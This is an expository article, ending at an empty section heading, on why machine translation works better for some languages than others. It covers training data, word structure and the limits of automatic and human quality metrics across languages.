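# Why machine translation works better for some languages than others: data size, data quality and word structure

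## How translation systems learn, and how languages build words

Machine translation is the use of computers to turn text in one language, the source language, into text in another, the target language. Since the mid-2010s, the leading systems have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the program reproduces a large set of example translations as well as it can, so nobody writes translation rules into it.

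The world has about 7,000 languages, and a single translation network may now cover hundreds of them with the same design and training procedure. The results still differ enormously from one language to the next. Explaining why a particular language does badly requires knowing roughly how such a network learns and how languages build words.

### Learning from paired sentences

Translation systems learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "The green witch arrived" and "Llegó la bruja verde". Before training starts, software cuts both sentences into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 8,000 to 32,000 entries in a translation system. Many systems build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which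 starts from single characters and merges neighbours that often occur together into longer pieces.

Training then pursues one number, the probability that the network gives to the correct target tokens *y* when it has the source tokens *x*:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

The right-hand side treats translation as a series of next-token predictions. Given the English sentence and the Spanish beginning "Llegó", the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token, "la". It is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training procedure adds up the penalties over every position in many sentences, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total.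 During training, each prediction is based on the preceding words of the reference translation, so the network makes its next prediction from "Llegó la" even if it gave another word a higher probability than "la".

When the network translates new text, it has no reference translation to follow. It picks a first token, adds it to its own input, and picks the next, repeating this until it produces a special end marker, as Oncevay (2023) explains in *Linguistic Typology for Neural Machine Translation*. A wrong token early in the sentence stays there and becomes part of the input for every later choice.

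The standard design has two parts. An encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent its tokens in context, and a decoder uses them to write the target sentence. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets the decoder weigh all the source tokens again. When translating "green witch" into "bruja verde", the decoder can therefore use "witch" to write "bruja" and "green" to write "verde", even though Spanish reverses the order.

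This procedure supplies no dictionary or grammar, so what the network can do with a word depends on how often the word's tokens appeared in training and which tokens appeared around them.

### Dedicated translators and prompted language models

Some networks are built only to translate. The usual point of comparison is NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder model for about 200 languages that Meta presented in *No Language Left Behind* (2022). Meta automatically collected hundreds of millions of sentence pairs for low-resource languages, which have little usable digital text, and commissioned human translations for 43 languages.

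A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, usually consists of only a decoder. It learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, most of it without accompanying translations, and it translates when a user asks it to. Its ability to translate between two languages comes from the text in those languages that its training data happens to include, so it has little ability in a language that rarely appears there.

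In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 systems, including both LLMs and dedicated translation systems, on 22 language pairs with 3,000 test sentences each. They first had to rewrite their prompt because some of the LLMs added commentary to the translation, a problem dedicated systems don't have. Most of the LLMs, which date from 2024 and 2025, translated less well on pairs with lower-resource languages such as Khmer and Tamil. The two NLLB models were more consistent across languages, but Google Translate and Tower-Plus, an LLM with extra training for translation, scored highest on most pairs. Architecture and training method evidently matter, but both kinds of system translate some languages better than others.

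The distinction between the two kinds has also become less clear. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) specialised a general language model, Meta's LLaMA 3, for translation both as a decoder-only model and as part of an encoder-decoder. The resulting models cover more than 1,600 languages in some way. Those with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general-purpose LLM with 70 billion, so size alone is a poor guide to translation quality.

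When an LLM has learned almost nothing about a language in training, a user can still put help in the prompt. *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) studies such cases, including Kalamang, a very small language of Indonesian New Guinea. Tests published in 2024 found scores near zero for Kalamang on chrF, a measure of character overlap with a human translation. Dictionary entries in the prompt give the model words, but do not show which sense of a word like "lead" the sentence needs or how the grammar fits together.

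### Parallel text, monolingual text and "low-resource"

An LLM trains largely on monolingual text, meaning text in one language without translations. Dedicated translation systems can use it too, and every written language has more of it than of parallel text. But each monolingual sentence is less useful than a parallel one, because a Fon sentence on its own shows what good Fon looks like without showing its English translation.

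Parallel text comes from wherever people have had reasons to translate. The proceedings of the European Parliament supply between 400,000 and 2 million sentences for each of 21 European languages, according to Jurafsky and Martin, and United Nations documents supply some 10 million in the organisation's six official languages. Most languages have no such institution behind them. Haddow, Bawden and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation*, counted the sentence pairs with English in OPUS, the largest public collection of translated text, and set them beside estimates of first-language speakers:

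| Language | Speakers | Sentence pairs with English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 267 million | 280 million |
| Myanmar (Burmese) | 30 million | 700,000 |
| Fon (West Africa) | 2 million | 35,000 |

French has about one sentence pair per speaker, while Burmese has one for every 43 speakers. In a multilingual system that added up its penalties over all sentence pairs, English–French would weigh 8,000 times as much as English–Fon. The counts date from September 2021 and cover only OPUS, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

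All 35,000 Fon pairs came from the publications of Jehovah's Witnesses, so a system trained on them would have learned from a lot of preaching and few practical texts such as hospital forms. The publishers later had the collection withdrawn over copyright.

Haddow and colleagues don't set a threshold for how little text makes a language low-resource, because resources form a continuum and any cut-off would be arbitrary. A language can also stop being low-resource when someone collects more text or finds a better way to borrow from a related language. The label doesn't depend on the number of speakers. Burmese has many speakers but is low-resource, while several European languages with few speakers are richly documented. Researchers often imitate scarcity by taking a small sample from a big language such as German, but Haddow and colleagues caution that a genuinely low-resource language usually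 has further problems that the sample lacks, such as noisy text, unrepresentative subject matter, and no reliable software even for identifying the language of a web page.

St. Lawrence Island Yupik, an endangered language of Alaska and the Russian Far East, is at the far end of the continuum. For *A Digital Corpus of St. Lawrence Island Yupik*, Schwartz, Chen and colleagues (2021) scanned and digitised most of the written Yupik they could find in a school library and an archive. The corpus has about 41,000 sentences, including about 16,000 from the New Testament and 13,000 from elementary-school readers.

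### How languages build words

Words consist of morphemes, the smallest pieces that carry a meaning or a grammatical function. English "houses" has two, "house" and "-s". A language's morphology is the way it combines morphemes into words, and linguists traditionally use it to sort languages into a few types.

In an analytic (or isolating) language, most words are a single morpheme. Vietnamese is the standard example. *Tôi ăn* means "I eat" and *tôi đã ăn* means "I ate". The separate word *đã* marks the past, and the verb *ăn* never changes. Yoruba, in West Africa, works in much the same way.

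A fusional language combines several meanings in one ending. In Spanish *hablo*, "I speak", the final *-o* marks first person, singular, present tense and indicative mood. The *-o* can't be split into a part that means "I" and a part that means "now", so a speaker has to replace the whole ending to change the tense, as in *habló*, "he or she spoke".

Turkish is agglutinative, meaning that it builds words by joining morphemes in sequence, each of which has its own function. *Evlerimizde*, "in our houses", divides into *ev-ler-imiz-de* (house + plural + our + in). Removing *-ler-* gives *evimizde*, "in our house".

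Polysynthetic languages take this much further, and one word can express a whole sentence. In *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling*, Schwartz, Tyers and colleagues (2020) cite a Yupik word from a reference grammar, *mangteghaghrugllangllaghyunghitunga*, which means "I didn't want to make a huge house". Its seven morphemes are, in order, "house", "big", "build", "want to", "not", a marker of the verb's mood, and "I". The boundaries between them are harder to see than in Turkish because sounds drop out or change where morphemes meet.

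For a network that learns from examples, the practical difference is the number of distinct words. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* compares English with Inuktitut, a polysynthetic relative of Yupik, using debates that the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada publishes in both languages. The comparison is unusually clean because both sides have the same content. Over 1.3 million sentence pairs, the English uses about 59,000 distinct words and the Inuktitut about 1.56 million. On average, a reader would meet a new word once in every 344 words of the English and once in every seven words of the Inuktitut.

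In Vietnamese or Spanish, an unfamiliar word usually has an unfamiliar stem. In Turkish, and even more in Yupik, readers also keep meeting new forms of stems they already know, and no corpus of realistic size will contain all of these forms. A translation system has to recognise or build the missing ones from their parts.

### Two scales behind the types

The type names are useful but crude. *Quantifying Synthesis and Fusion and their Impact on Machine Translation* (Oncevay, Ataman and colleagues, 2022) follows the linguist Thomas Payne in replacing them with two measurements, which it applies to single words and sentences as well as whole languages.

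The first, synthesis, is the number of morphemes divided by the number of words. Mandarin's is close to 1. Oncevay reports that Payne classes a language below 2 as isolating, one between 2 and 3 as synthetic, and one above 3 as polysynthetic, though linguists dispute where the last band should begin. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* points out that Turkish and Finnish, which computing research often treats as the extreme cases, are closer to the average among the world's languages.

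The other measurement, fusion, is the share of joints inside words that are fused, from 0 (agglutinative) to 1 (fusional). *Habló* has one visible joint, between *habl-* and *-ó*. The ending carries five features (mood, person, number, tense and aspect) in one morpheme, which makes four hidden joints, so four of the five joints are fused and the score is 0.8. *Hablaremos*, "we will talk", splits into *habl-are-mos*. It has two visible joints and two fused ones, because *-are-* combines future tense with indicative mood and *-mos* combines first person with plural, so its score is 0.5. *Hablo*, with four features in its ending, scores 0.75, and *hablando*, "talking", scores 0.

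Scoring words individually shows that labels such as "agglutinative" fit languages only loosely. Oncevay and colleagues found that 1,411 of the 6,317 verbs in a Spanish news test set had no fusion. In a Turkish news set, 5,899 of the 10,680 nouns consisted of a single morpheme, so more than half looked analytic even though Turkish is a textbook agglutinative language. The same paper also cites an ordinary English sentence from Payne that is strongly agglutinative by this measure, because only one in eight of its joints between morphemes is fused.

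Software can estimate synthesis for languages that have a good morphological analyser, but fusion still needs hand annotation, which is why the fusion study covers little besides Spanish. The scales are also not fully independent in practice. If all of a language's words are single morphemes, no morphemes are joined within words, so its fusion score is meaningless. Scores also depend on the text, so one from news reports may not apply to conversation.

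### Same architecture, different results

If the same architecture and training procedure produce good translations for one language and bad ones for another, the most obvious explanation is the amount of training data. A second is data quality, since a large corpus may consist of misaligned sentences, text in the wrong language, or one narrow kind of writing. A third is the structure of the language and how the model's tokens represent it. Token boundaries depend on how often letter sequences occur in the corpus used to build the vocabulary, and they need not match the boundaries between morphemes. A language might therefore do badly because its words are intrinsically hard to predict, or because a vocabulary that suits other languages splits them poorly. These two problems call for different responses.

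The possible causes of poor translation tend to occur together. Yupik has long words and little text, most of it of two or three kinds, so we can't tell from its translation scores alone which of these is responsible. Comparing Inuktitut with Fon helps separate the causes. Inuktitut builds words much as Yupik does, but it has more than a million sentence pairs with English from parliamentary proceedings. Fon has only 35,000 sentence pairs, but it is an analytic language, whose words should give a tokeniser little trouble. Inuktitut should translate worse than Fon if word structure is the main obstacle, and better if the amount of data is.

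## Measuring quality so that languages can be compared

Comparing how well machine translation works for Inuktitut and Fon requires a measure of quality that means the same thing in both languages. The usual automatic scores don't meet that requirement. They compare a system's output with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. Their designers wanted a quick way to choose between systems that translate into the same language. How well the scores work for comparing different languages depends on what they count.

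### BLEU and chrF

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts words. For each length n from one to four, the software works out a precision pₙ, the share of the n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. In the usual form, described in *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), all four lengths weigh the same:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, BP equals e^(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference. Without this penalty, a system could score well by outputting only the words most likely to be correct. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

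BLEU penalizes single mistakes heavily because it multiplies the precisions. Suppose an eight-word output differs from the reference only in its fourth word. Then 7 of 8 single words match, as do 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 four-word sequences. The product is 1/16 and its fourth root is 1/2, so one wrong word halves the score. A short text often has no matching four-word sequence, which makes the whole score zero. Software therefore substitutes a small value or pools the counts over the whole test set. Pooling is more common, although *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024) found that averaging sentence scores agrees better with human judges.

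chrF works on characters. The software drops the spaces and compares sequences of one to six characters. It averages the precision over the six lengths (chrP) and does the same for recall (chrR), the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains. The standard definition, as *Out of the BLEU* (2022) sets it out, combines them with β = 2, which gives recall more weight:

chrF = (1 + β²) · chrP · chrR / (β² · chrP + chrR)

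Suppose the reference translation contains the Turkish word *evlerimizde*, "in our houses", and the system writes *evlerimizden*, "from our houses". BLEU counts the whole word as wrong, so the system gets no credit for "house", the plural or "our". For chrF, every character sequence in the reference also occurs in the output, so recall is 1. The output has one extra letter, so its precisions run from 11/12 for single characters down to 6/7 for sequences of six, and they average 0.891. The chrF score is 5 × 0.891 / (4 × 0.891 + 1) = 0.976, or 97.6 out of 100, even though the translation says "from" instead of "in".

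In English, the same mistake would be to output "from our houses" when the reference is "in our houses". Two of the three words match, and chrF is 72. The error therefore looks worse in Turkish when measured by words, but worse in English when measured by characters.

### Why scores into different languages don't line up

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, state that BLEU scores can be compared only when the target language, the test set and the way of splitting words all stay the same. "I will have been programming" is five words in English, so a system that gets most of them right earns partial credit. If another language expresses the same meaning in one word, the system must get that whole word right to earn any credit. Splitting words into smaller pieces before counting gives more partial credit, but unevenly, because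 a tokeniser splits some languages much more finely than others.

BLEU scores for different source languages can be compared if the target stays the same, because every output is then scored against the same references. In one experiment, Lithuanian into English scored 37.6 BLEU and Spanish into English scored 50.6, so it was fair to conclude that Lithuanian was harder to translate from. The scores for English into Lithuanian (31.0) and English into Spanish (50.2) don't show that Lithuanian was harder to translate into, because the references were in different languages.

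To compare targets, Bugliarello and colleagues turned from word overlap to probabilities. If the logarithms in the training penalty are to base 2, the penalties for a sentence add up to the number of bits the sentence costs the model, and the average cost over a test set is the model's cross-entropy, an estimate of how uncertain the text is. A translation model needs fewer bits than a model that has to guess the target text blind, because the source sentence tells it most of what is coming. But some languages cost more bits than others before any translating starts. The measure they proposed, cross-mutual information (XMI), subtracts one cost from the other:

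XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

H_LM(T) is the average number of bits needed to encode a target sentence with a language model that uses only the target language. H_MT(T | S) is the average number needed with the translation model, which also uses the source sentence. The difference is the average number of bits saved by using the source, which measures how much information the system carried over from it.

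The experiment kept nearly everything else constant. The researchers took 190,733 training sentences that existed in all 21 languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so every system learned from the same content in the same quantity. They trained 40 systems of identical design, one into and one out of English for each of the other 20 languages, along with matching language models built like the systems' decoders. They then tested on 2,000 other sentences.

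| Direction | BLEU | H_LM (bits) | H_MT (bits) | XMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Finnish | 30.5 | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 |
| Finnish → English | 38.2 | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| Out of English, average | 38.7 | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |
| Into English, average | 43.5 | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |

BLEU was higher for translation into English than out of it for every language except French. XMI was higher out of English for all 20 languages. The paper takes its title from the XMI result, which contradicted the common reading of BLEU tables.

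The word "easier" needs some care here, because the translation models ended up almost equally uncertain in both directions, at 57.5 and 57.3 bits. The language models were about five bits per sentence more uncertain about the other languages than about English, so systems translating into those languages gained more information from the source. But someone who has to read the output cares about the uncertainty that remains, and by that measure neither direction was clearly easier.

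XMI has other limits. A poorly trained language model overstates H_LM, and therefore XMI, and 190,733 sentences is a small training set, especially for languages with many word forms. The method also needs the translation model's probabilities and a matching language model, which customers of commercial systems don't have. Because every language had the same amount of text, the result doesn't show how well translation works for languages with only 35,000 sentence pairs. But that control makes XMI useful for testing the effect of word structure, and the study's finding on the type/token ratio, a rough measure of how varied word forms are, is relevant to that question.

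### Learned metrics and the languages they don't know

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the ratings that people gave to earlier translations. COMET, the best known, passes the source, the output and usually a reference through a multilingual encoder called XLM-R and converts the resulting numbers into one score. Because it compares representations of meaning instead of letters, it can give a good paraphrase a high score. But its accuracy depends on how well the encoder represents the language, and both the encoder's training text and the human ratings come mostly from well-resourced languages.

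Translations of equal quality can get different scores even in languages that these metrics handle. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this with 102 sentences from FLORES+, a test set with professional translations of the same sentences in more than 200 languages. The researchers had GPT-4o insert serious errors into the reference translations in nine languages, including German, Japanese, Lao and Sinhala. Native speakers removed unsuitable errors, and the researchers then combined up to five errors in a sentence. By construction, a sentence with three errors has the same quality in every language.

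With one error per sentence, the scores still differed between languages, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the mean for COMET, 7.6% for chrF and 22.8% for MetricX-23, a learned metric from Google. With five errors, COMET reached 7.6% and chrF 16.2%. Part of this increase occurs because the mean falls as errors are added, but it still implies that scores are least comparable where translation is worst. The test covered only errors of meaning, not of grammar, where languages probably differ more.

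Outside the encoder's training languages, scores can lose contact with quality altogether. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, scored four language models released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,500 sentences per language, and native or fluent speakers rated 50 sentences from three of them. XLM-R's 100 training languages include Hausa but not Fongbe, which is another name for Fon. For Fongbe, COMET ordered the models exactly backwards compared with BLEU:

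| Model (English → Fongbe) | BLEU | COMET | Human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.18 | 0.356 | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.97 | 0.365 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.87 | 0.375 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.432 | not rated |

Part of the reason is that the encoder barely distinguishes between sentences in these languages. Unrelated sentences in a language it handles well typically have a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 means identical. For Fongbe the figure was 0.996, so nearly any output scores as similar to nearly any reference. Hausa is on the encoder's language list, but its figure was 0.995, so being listed doesn't guarantee that the encoder can tell sentences apart. COMET ranked the systems more plausibly for Hausa, but it put Claude Sonnet 4 first, while the human raters preferred GPT-4o Mini, by 4.46 to 4.19.

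A low rate of unknown tokens does not prove coverage either. Only 0.33% of Fongbe tokens fell outside the encoder's vocabulary, compared with 4.67% for Hausa. Adjovi and colleagues think this is because the tokeniser cut unfamiliar Fongbe words into single characters, which are in the vocabulary but carry no meaning.

The paper recommends chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs, as the main metric, but the support for this is weaker than it suggests. It reports perfect rank agreement between chrF++ and the human raters for Fongbe, yet its printed rankings differ on second and third place. Those two models were rated 1.03 and 1.05 out of 5, so they are equally useless in any case. For Hausa, chrF++ placed the raters' favourite third of three, though by a tiny margin.

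A metric's scores can also depend on the script a translation is written in. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, took 7,000 human-rated translations from English into five Indian languages and converted them from their native scripts into Latin letters, keeping the content and ratings the same. COMET's score for one Malayalam translation that annotators had marked as flawless fell from 94.4 to 56.2. Its rank correlation with the human ratings dropped in all five languages, for example from 0.63 to 0.24 in Tamil. The correlation fell by less than 0.07 for metrics that only compare characters or words, such as chrF and BLEU.

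The scores shift because XLM-R's vocabulary has few whole units for romanised Tamil, so the tokeniser breaks the text into many short pieces, each with little information. Tokens per word rose by 78% relative to English. Other members of the COMET family use the same vocabulary, but Salvin and Hingmire have not yet tested whether their scores shift in the same way.

They also found a bias among the native scripts. The two languages written in Devanagari, Hindi and Marathi, averaged about 72, while Gujarati, Tamil and Malayalam averaged 84 to 86. Romanising the text shrank the gap between Hindi and Gujarati from 14 points to 2, which they take as proof that script caused it. The result is suggestive, but gaps between languages also shrink when a metric can no longer distinguish good translations from bad ones. Oddly, the languages for which the tokeniser used the most pieces per unit of information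 got the highest native-script scores, so poor coverage does not reliably lower scores. Raters judged only the native-script text, and their ratings were reused for the romanised versions.

Both groups offer corrections, and they suit different purposes. Salvin and Hingmire keep only the rank of each score within its language and script, then map the ranks onto one shared distribution. This raised agreement with the human ratings, pooled over all languages and scripts, from 0.300 to 0.399, but it assumes that translations into every language are about equally good. If the Hindi output is worse than the Malayalam, the correction removes the difference that a comparison of languages is meant to find. *XQ-MEval* subtracts each language's average score and divides by its standard deviation. It calculates both figures from its texts with known numbers of errors, so real differences in quality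 remain. However, COMET's rank correlation with the known quality of single translations in nine languages rose only from 0.42 to 0.48, and someone has to build and check such texts for every new language.

### People and language models as judges

Human error marking has the strongest case for producing scores that can be compared across languages. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, an annotator marks each error in a translation, names its type and deducts points, typically 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Since the deduction for an omission is the same in Lao as in German, the totals should be comparable. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, tests automatic metrics in 21 language pairs against human ratings from a related protocol, cESA, in which people mark the erroneous stretches of text and rate their severity.

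Annotators are scarce and not always consistent. The WMT organisers had to drop English–Korean from the 2026 evaluation because they couldn't get human ratings for it, even though Korean is widely spoken. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) describe an error-detection model trained at Cohere on human labels alone. It did only slightly better than an untrained baseline, and they suspect inconsistent annotation. Equal deductions also don't settle what counts as one error. If the Turkish word *evlerimizden* has one wrong ending, the whole word is wrong, and whether that deserves a deduction of 1 point or 5 depends on the sentence and the annotator.

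Rating similarity of meaning is quicker. For No Language Left Behind, Meta used a five-point scale called XSTS, on which bilingual raters judge how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves, with little attention to style. Raters in different languages also scored a common set of items, so that Meta could adjust for strict and lenient groups. Ratings of Hausa and Fongbe on a similar five-point scale, without such an adjustment, clearly separated usable Hausa from unusable Fongbe, where the learned metrics gave unclear results. But each language had only three raters and 50 sentences, and the scale can't distinguish between bad systems when they all score near 1. The Fongbe evaluators also rated their own speaking at 4.6 out of 5, but their reading at 3.0 and their writing at 2.0. Few Fongbe speakers have studied the written language at school, so better recruiting wouldn't easily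 solve this problem.

Large language models now do much of this work. A user prompts the model to find errors or give a score, often without a reference translation, which makes the method attractive for languages that lack good references. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026) found that BLEU and chrF correlated only weakly with two experts' ratings on 100 Sanskrit sentences. It also tested an LLM judge, GEMBA, with and without references, and described the result as encouraging for fields where references are scarce.

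LLM judges are weak in the languages that their underlying model handles poorly. When Kocmi and colleagues used an LLM judge to reward their translation model during training, quality fell in a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. The choice of judge can also greatly change a system's ranking. In their results table, Google Translate ranks third of the 14 systems scored with xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, but 14th of all 16 on the LLM judge's scores. The two sets of scores come from different test sets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

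In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) built a judge from GPT-4.1 mini and ran it on the outputs of the WMT systems. In languages with rich word forms, it flagged ordinary case and gender endings on a repeated term as inconsistencies, and they had to filter out the mildest of these flags. They rank systems only within each language pair, because the number of errors the judge finds varies by language. Human translations made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, while those that people wrote from scratch ranked 13th. The corrected translations may have been better, or the judge may rate text higher when it stays close to the source, which would lower the rank of freer human translations. Kim and colleagues say they can't tell which without human ratings.

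### A procedure for comparing languages

For most languages, FLORES+ is the place to start because it has the same content in each of them. Somebody who reads the language should look at 50 or so references before trusting any score. When Adjovi and colleagues did this for their own web-collected Fongbe references, they found garbled characters and a Chinese sentence, and a third of the material came from religious texts. A public test set may also be in an LLM's training data, which would inflate the LLM's scores.

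They advise using at least 2,500 test sentences, more than FLORES+ has in its test portion, but their evidence for that number is weak. Claude Sonnet 4's BLEU for Hausa was 2.84 on a sample of 1,000 sentences and 14.91 on 10,000, a difference that looks more like a faulty run than sampling variation. It is safer to redraw the test sentences at random several thousand times and check how often the systems keep the same ranking.

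It makes sense to compute chrF and BLEU with fixed, published settings, and to add a learned metric only after testing it on the language. The test should cover whether the metric's encoder saw the language in training, how many tokens it uses per word compared with English, and how similar it rates unrelated sentences. Adjovi and colleagues distrust any encoder that gives unrelated sentences an average similarity above 0.9. A cruder test is to pair sources with the wrong translations and see whether the score drops sharply. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) tested metrics on 68 kinds of translation error in *ACES* and recommend combining metrics with different strengths, which also guards against the *evlerimizden* problem.

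| Comparison | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Two systems, same pair of languages | BLEU and chrF on the same test set, a learned metric that passed the checks, then human ratings |
| Two source languages, same target | BLEU or chrF, because the references are identical |
| Two target languages | Human error marking under one set of guidelines, or XMI if someone can train matching models |
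| The two directions of one pair | As for two target languages, with the original language of the test text on record |
| An average over many languages | Ranks within each language, or scores normalised on text of known quality |

The language a test text was first written in matters because translated text tends to keep the phrasing and word order of its source, which is known as translationese. The translators of FLORES+ started from English, so a test from Yoruba into English gives the system Yoruba that already leans towards English, and the reference is the English original. Text originally written in Yoruba will probably be harder to translate. In tests from English, the source is natural but the references are translations, so a literal output is likely to overlap with them more than a free one. Alastruey and colleagues found that automatic metrics tend to overrate literal translations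 even compared with human judges. References made by correcting machine output, which WMT used in 2026 alongside synthetic ones, could similarly favour systems that resemble the one that produced the draft.

Bugliarello and colleagues could not control for translationese either, because a sentence in the parliamentary proceedings may originally have been in any of the languages. They therefore did not measure its effect on the comparison between directions. An evaluator can report results separately by original language, and test translation out of a language on text that its speakers wrote. Meta's BOUQuET test set partly allows this, since its source sentences were originally written in several languages other than English. For a small language, the most realistic option may be a few hundred sentences from local news, letters or clinic leaflets, with a bilingual speaker to mark the errors.

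## How large the gap is now, and in which direction

In late 2026, the strongest systems score almost as well on several dozen lower-resource languages as on the major ones, at least when language models do the scoring. Smaller systems still translate much worse outside the major languages, and usable translation is rare for the thousand or more languages beyond those. The gap also depends on the direction, because many systems can translate out of languages they can barely translate into.

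### What human raters found at WMT

The yearly WMT competition is the best-known test of machine translation in which people judge the output. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams entered 36 of them, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translators. Human annotators rated translations for 15 of the 30 language pairs, mostly by marking errors and then scoring each passage.

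The organisers made the test hard on purpose. They collected whole documents that people had originally written in the source language. For news, social media and speech, they used a model to predict, from the source text alone, how badly systems would translate each document, and kept the most difficult ones.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The human translations made for the test reached the winning group (the entries that the ratings could not clearly separate from the best) in only six of 15 pairs. The results in the other nine don't establish that machines had overtaken translators, because a human translation can also rank low if the translator did poor work or annotators prefer smoother text. Ranking first also doesn't show that a system translates well. The best system for a language such as Maasai or Bhojpuri, both new in 2025, could still be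 bad.

In 2026 the competition moved further towards small languages. WMT (2026) lists 23 translation directions, with Kazakh, Eastern Armenian, Belarusian, Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin among the new target languages. Kazakh is agglutinative, like Turkish. Ligurian and Ladin have few speakers but belong to the same family as Italian, so translating into them tests how much a system can use what it has learned from a well-documented related language.

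The rating method has also changed. Annotators now score contrastively, judging competing translations of a passage against each other, and WMT planned to include every system while sampling the weaker ones less and less often. This is an efficient way to find the best system for translating into Ladin, but it is probably less suited to finding out whether Ladin output is worse than Czech output, since a contrastive score depends partly on the competing translations. The small languages also appear only as targets. All 23 directions start from English, Czech or Chinese, so the competition measures how well systems translate into Northern Sámi but not from it.

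### Automatic scores for almost a hundred languages

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report from Tencent's Hunyuan team, has a broader comparison. The team tested its own models and about 30 other system configurations on sentences from an earlier release of FLORES+, first in 33 languages and then in 64 more lower-resource ones. Two language models compared each output with the reference translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The figures below average the scores for translation into and out of English.

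| System | 33-language set | 64 lower-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (thinking) | 95.1 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (thinking) | 95.2 | 93.8 | −1.3 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | 94.8 | 92.7 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.2 | 85.8 | −7.4 |
| Microsoft Translator | 89.1 | 79.4 | −9.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88.3 | 68.4 | −19.9 |
| Tower-Plus-72B | 80.3 | 55.8 | −24.5 |

"Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers. Gemma 4 E4B is a small model for local devices, so people who need translation without an internet connection face a much larger gap than people who can pay for the best service. The gap can close quickly. The previous Hunyuan model of the same size covered 38 languages and scored 67.8 on the lower-resource set. Its successor covers 102 languages and scored 92.7.

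The small differences in the top rows need caution, because the FLORES sentences may be in the models' training data and one of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also being tested. Its thinking version got the highest scores in both columns. Scores also depend on the choice of judge. For translation between Mandarin and five languages or varieties of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 under the two-model judge and 71.8 under a different one. On the 33-language set, with English, it scored 95.2 and 91.8. Its score on the languages of China was therefore 3 points lower under the first method and 20 points lower under the second, and only people who read Tibetan or Uyghur could tell which difference is more accurate.

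Even in major languages, automatic metrics agree only loosely with people about strong systems. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used outputs from the 2025 competition to check whether metrics ranked translations of the same passage as the annotators had. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best older learned metric reached 0.05 for English–Chinese and 0.09 for English–Russian, while the best language-model judges reached 0.23 and 0.31. A difference of a point or two between strong systems therefore means little, though a 20-point drop within one system is harder to dismiss as metric error.

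*Hy-MT3* also reports automatic scores on the 2026 competition's test. GPT-6.1 Sol got 89.5, Hy-MT3-30B 85.6 and Microsoft Translator 66.5, all well below their FLORES scores. Tencent's team left three of the competition's smallest languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi, out of these averages.

The WMT24++ test set covers 54 target languages and regional varieties, and has both a first human translation and an edited version. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) scored the human first drafts and machine translations against the edited version with MetricX-24, on which 0 is best and 25 worst. The human drafts averaged 3.0, Gemma 4 31B 3.3, and the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 model 6.9. The drafts had an advantage because the editors left more than half of the segments unchanged. Gemma 4 31B, an openly available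 model, is close to a professional first draft on average, although that average can hide poor results in several languages.

### Translating there and back

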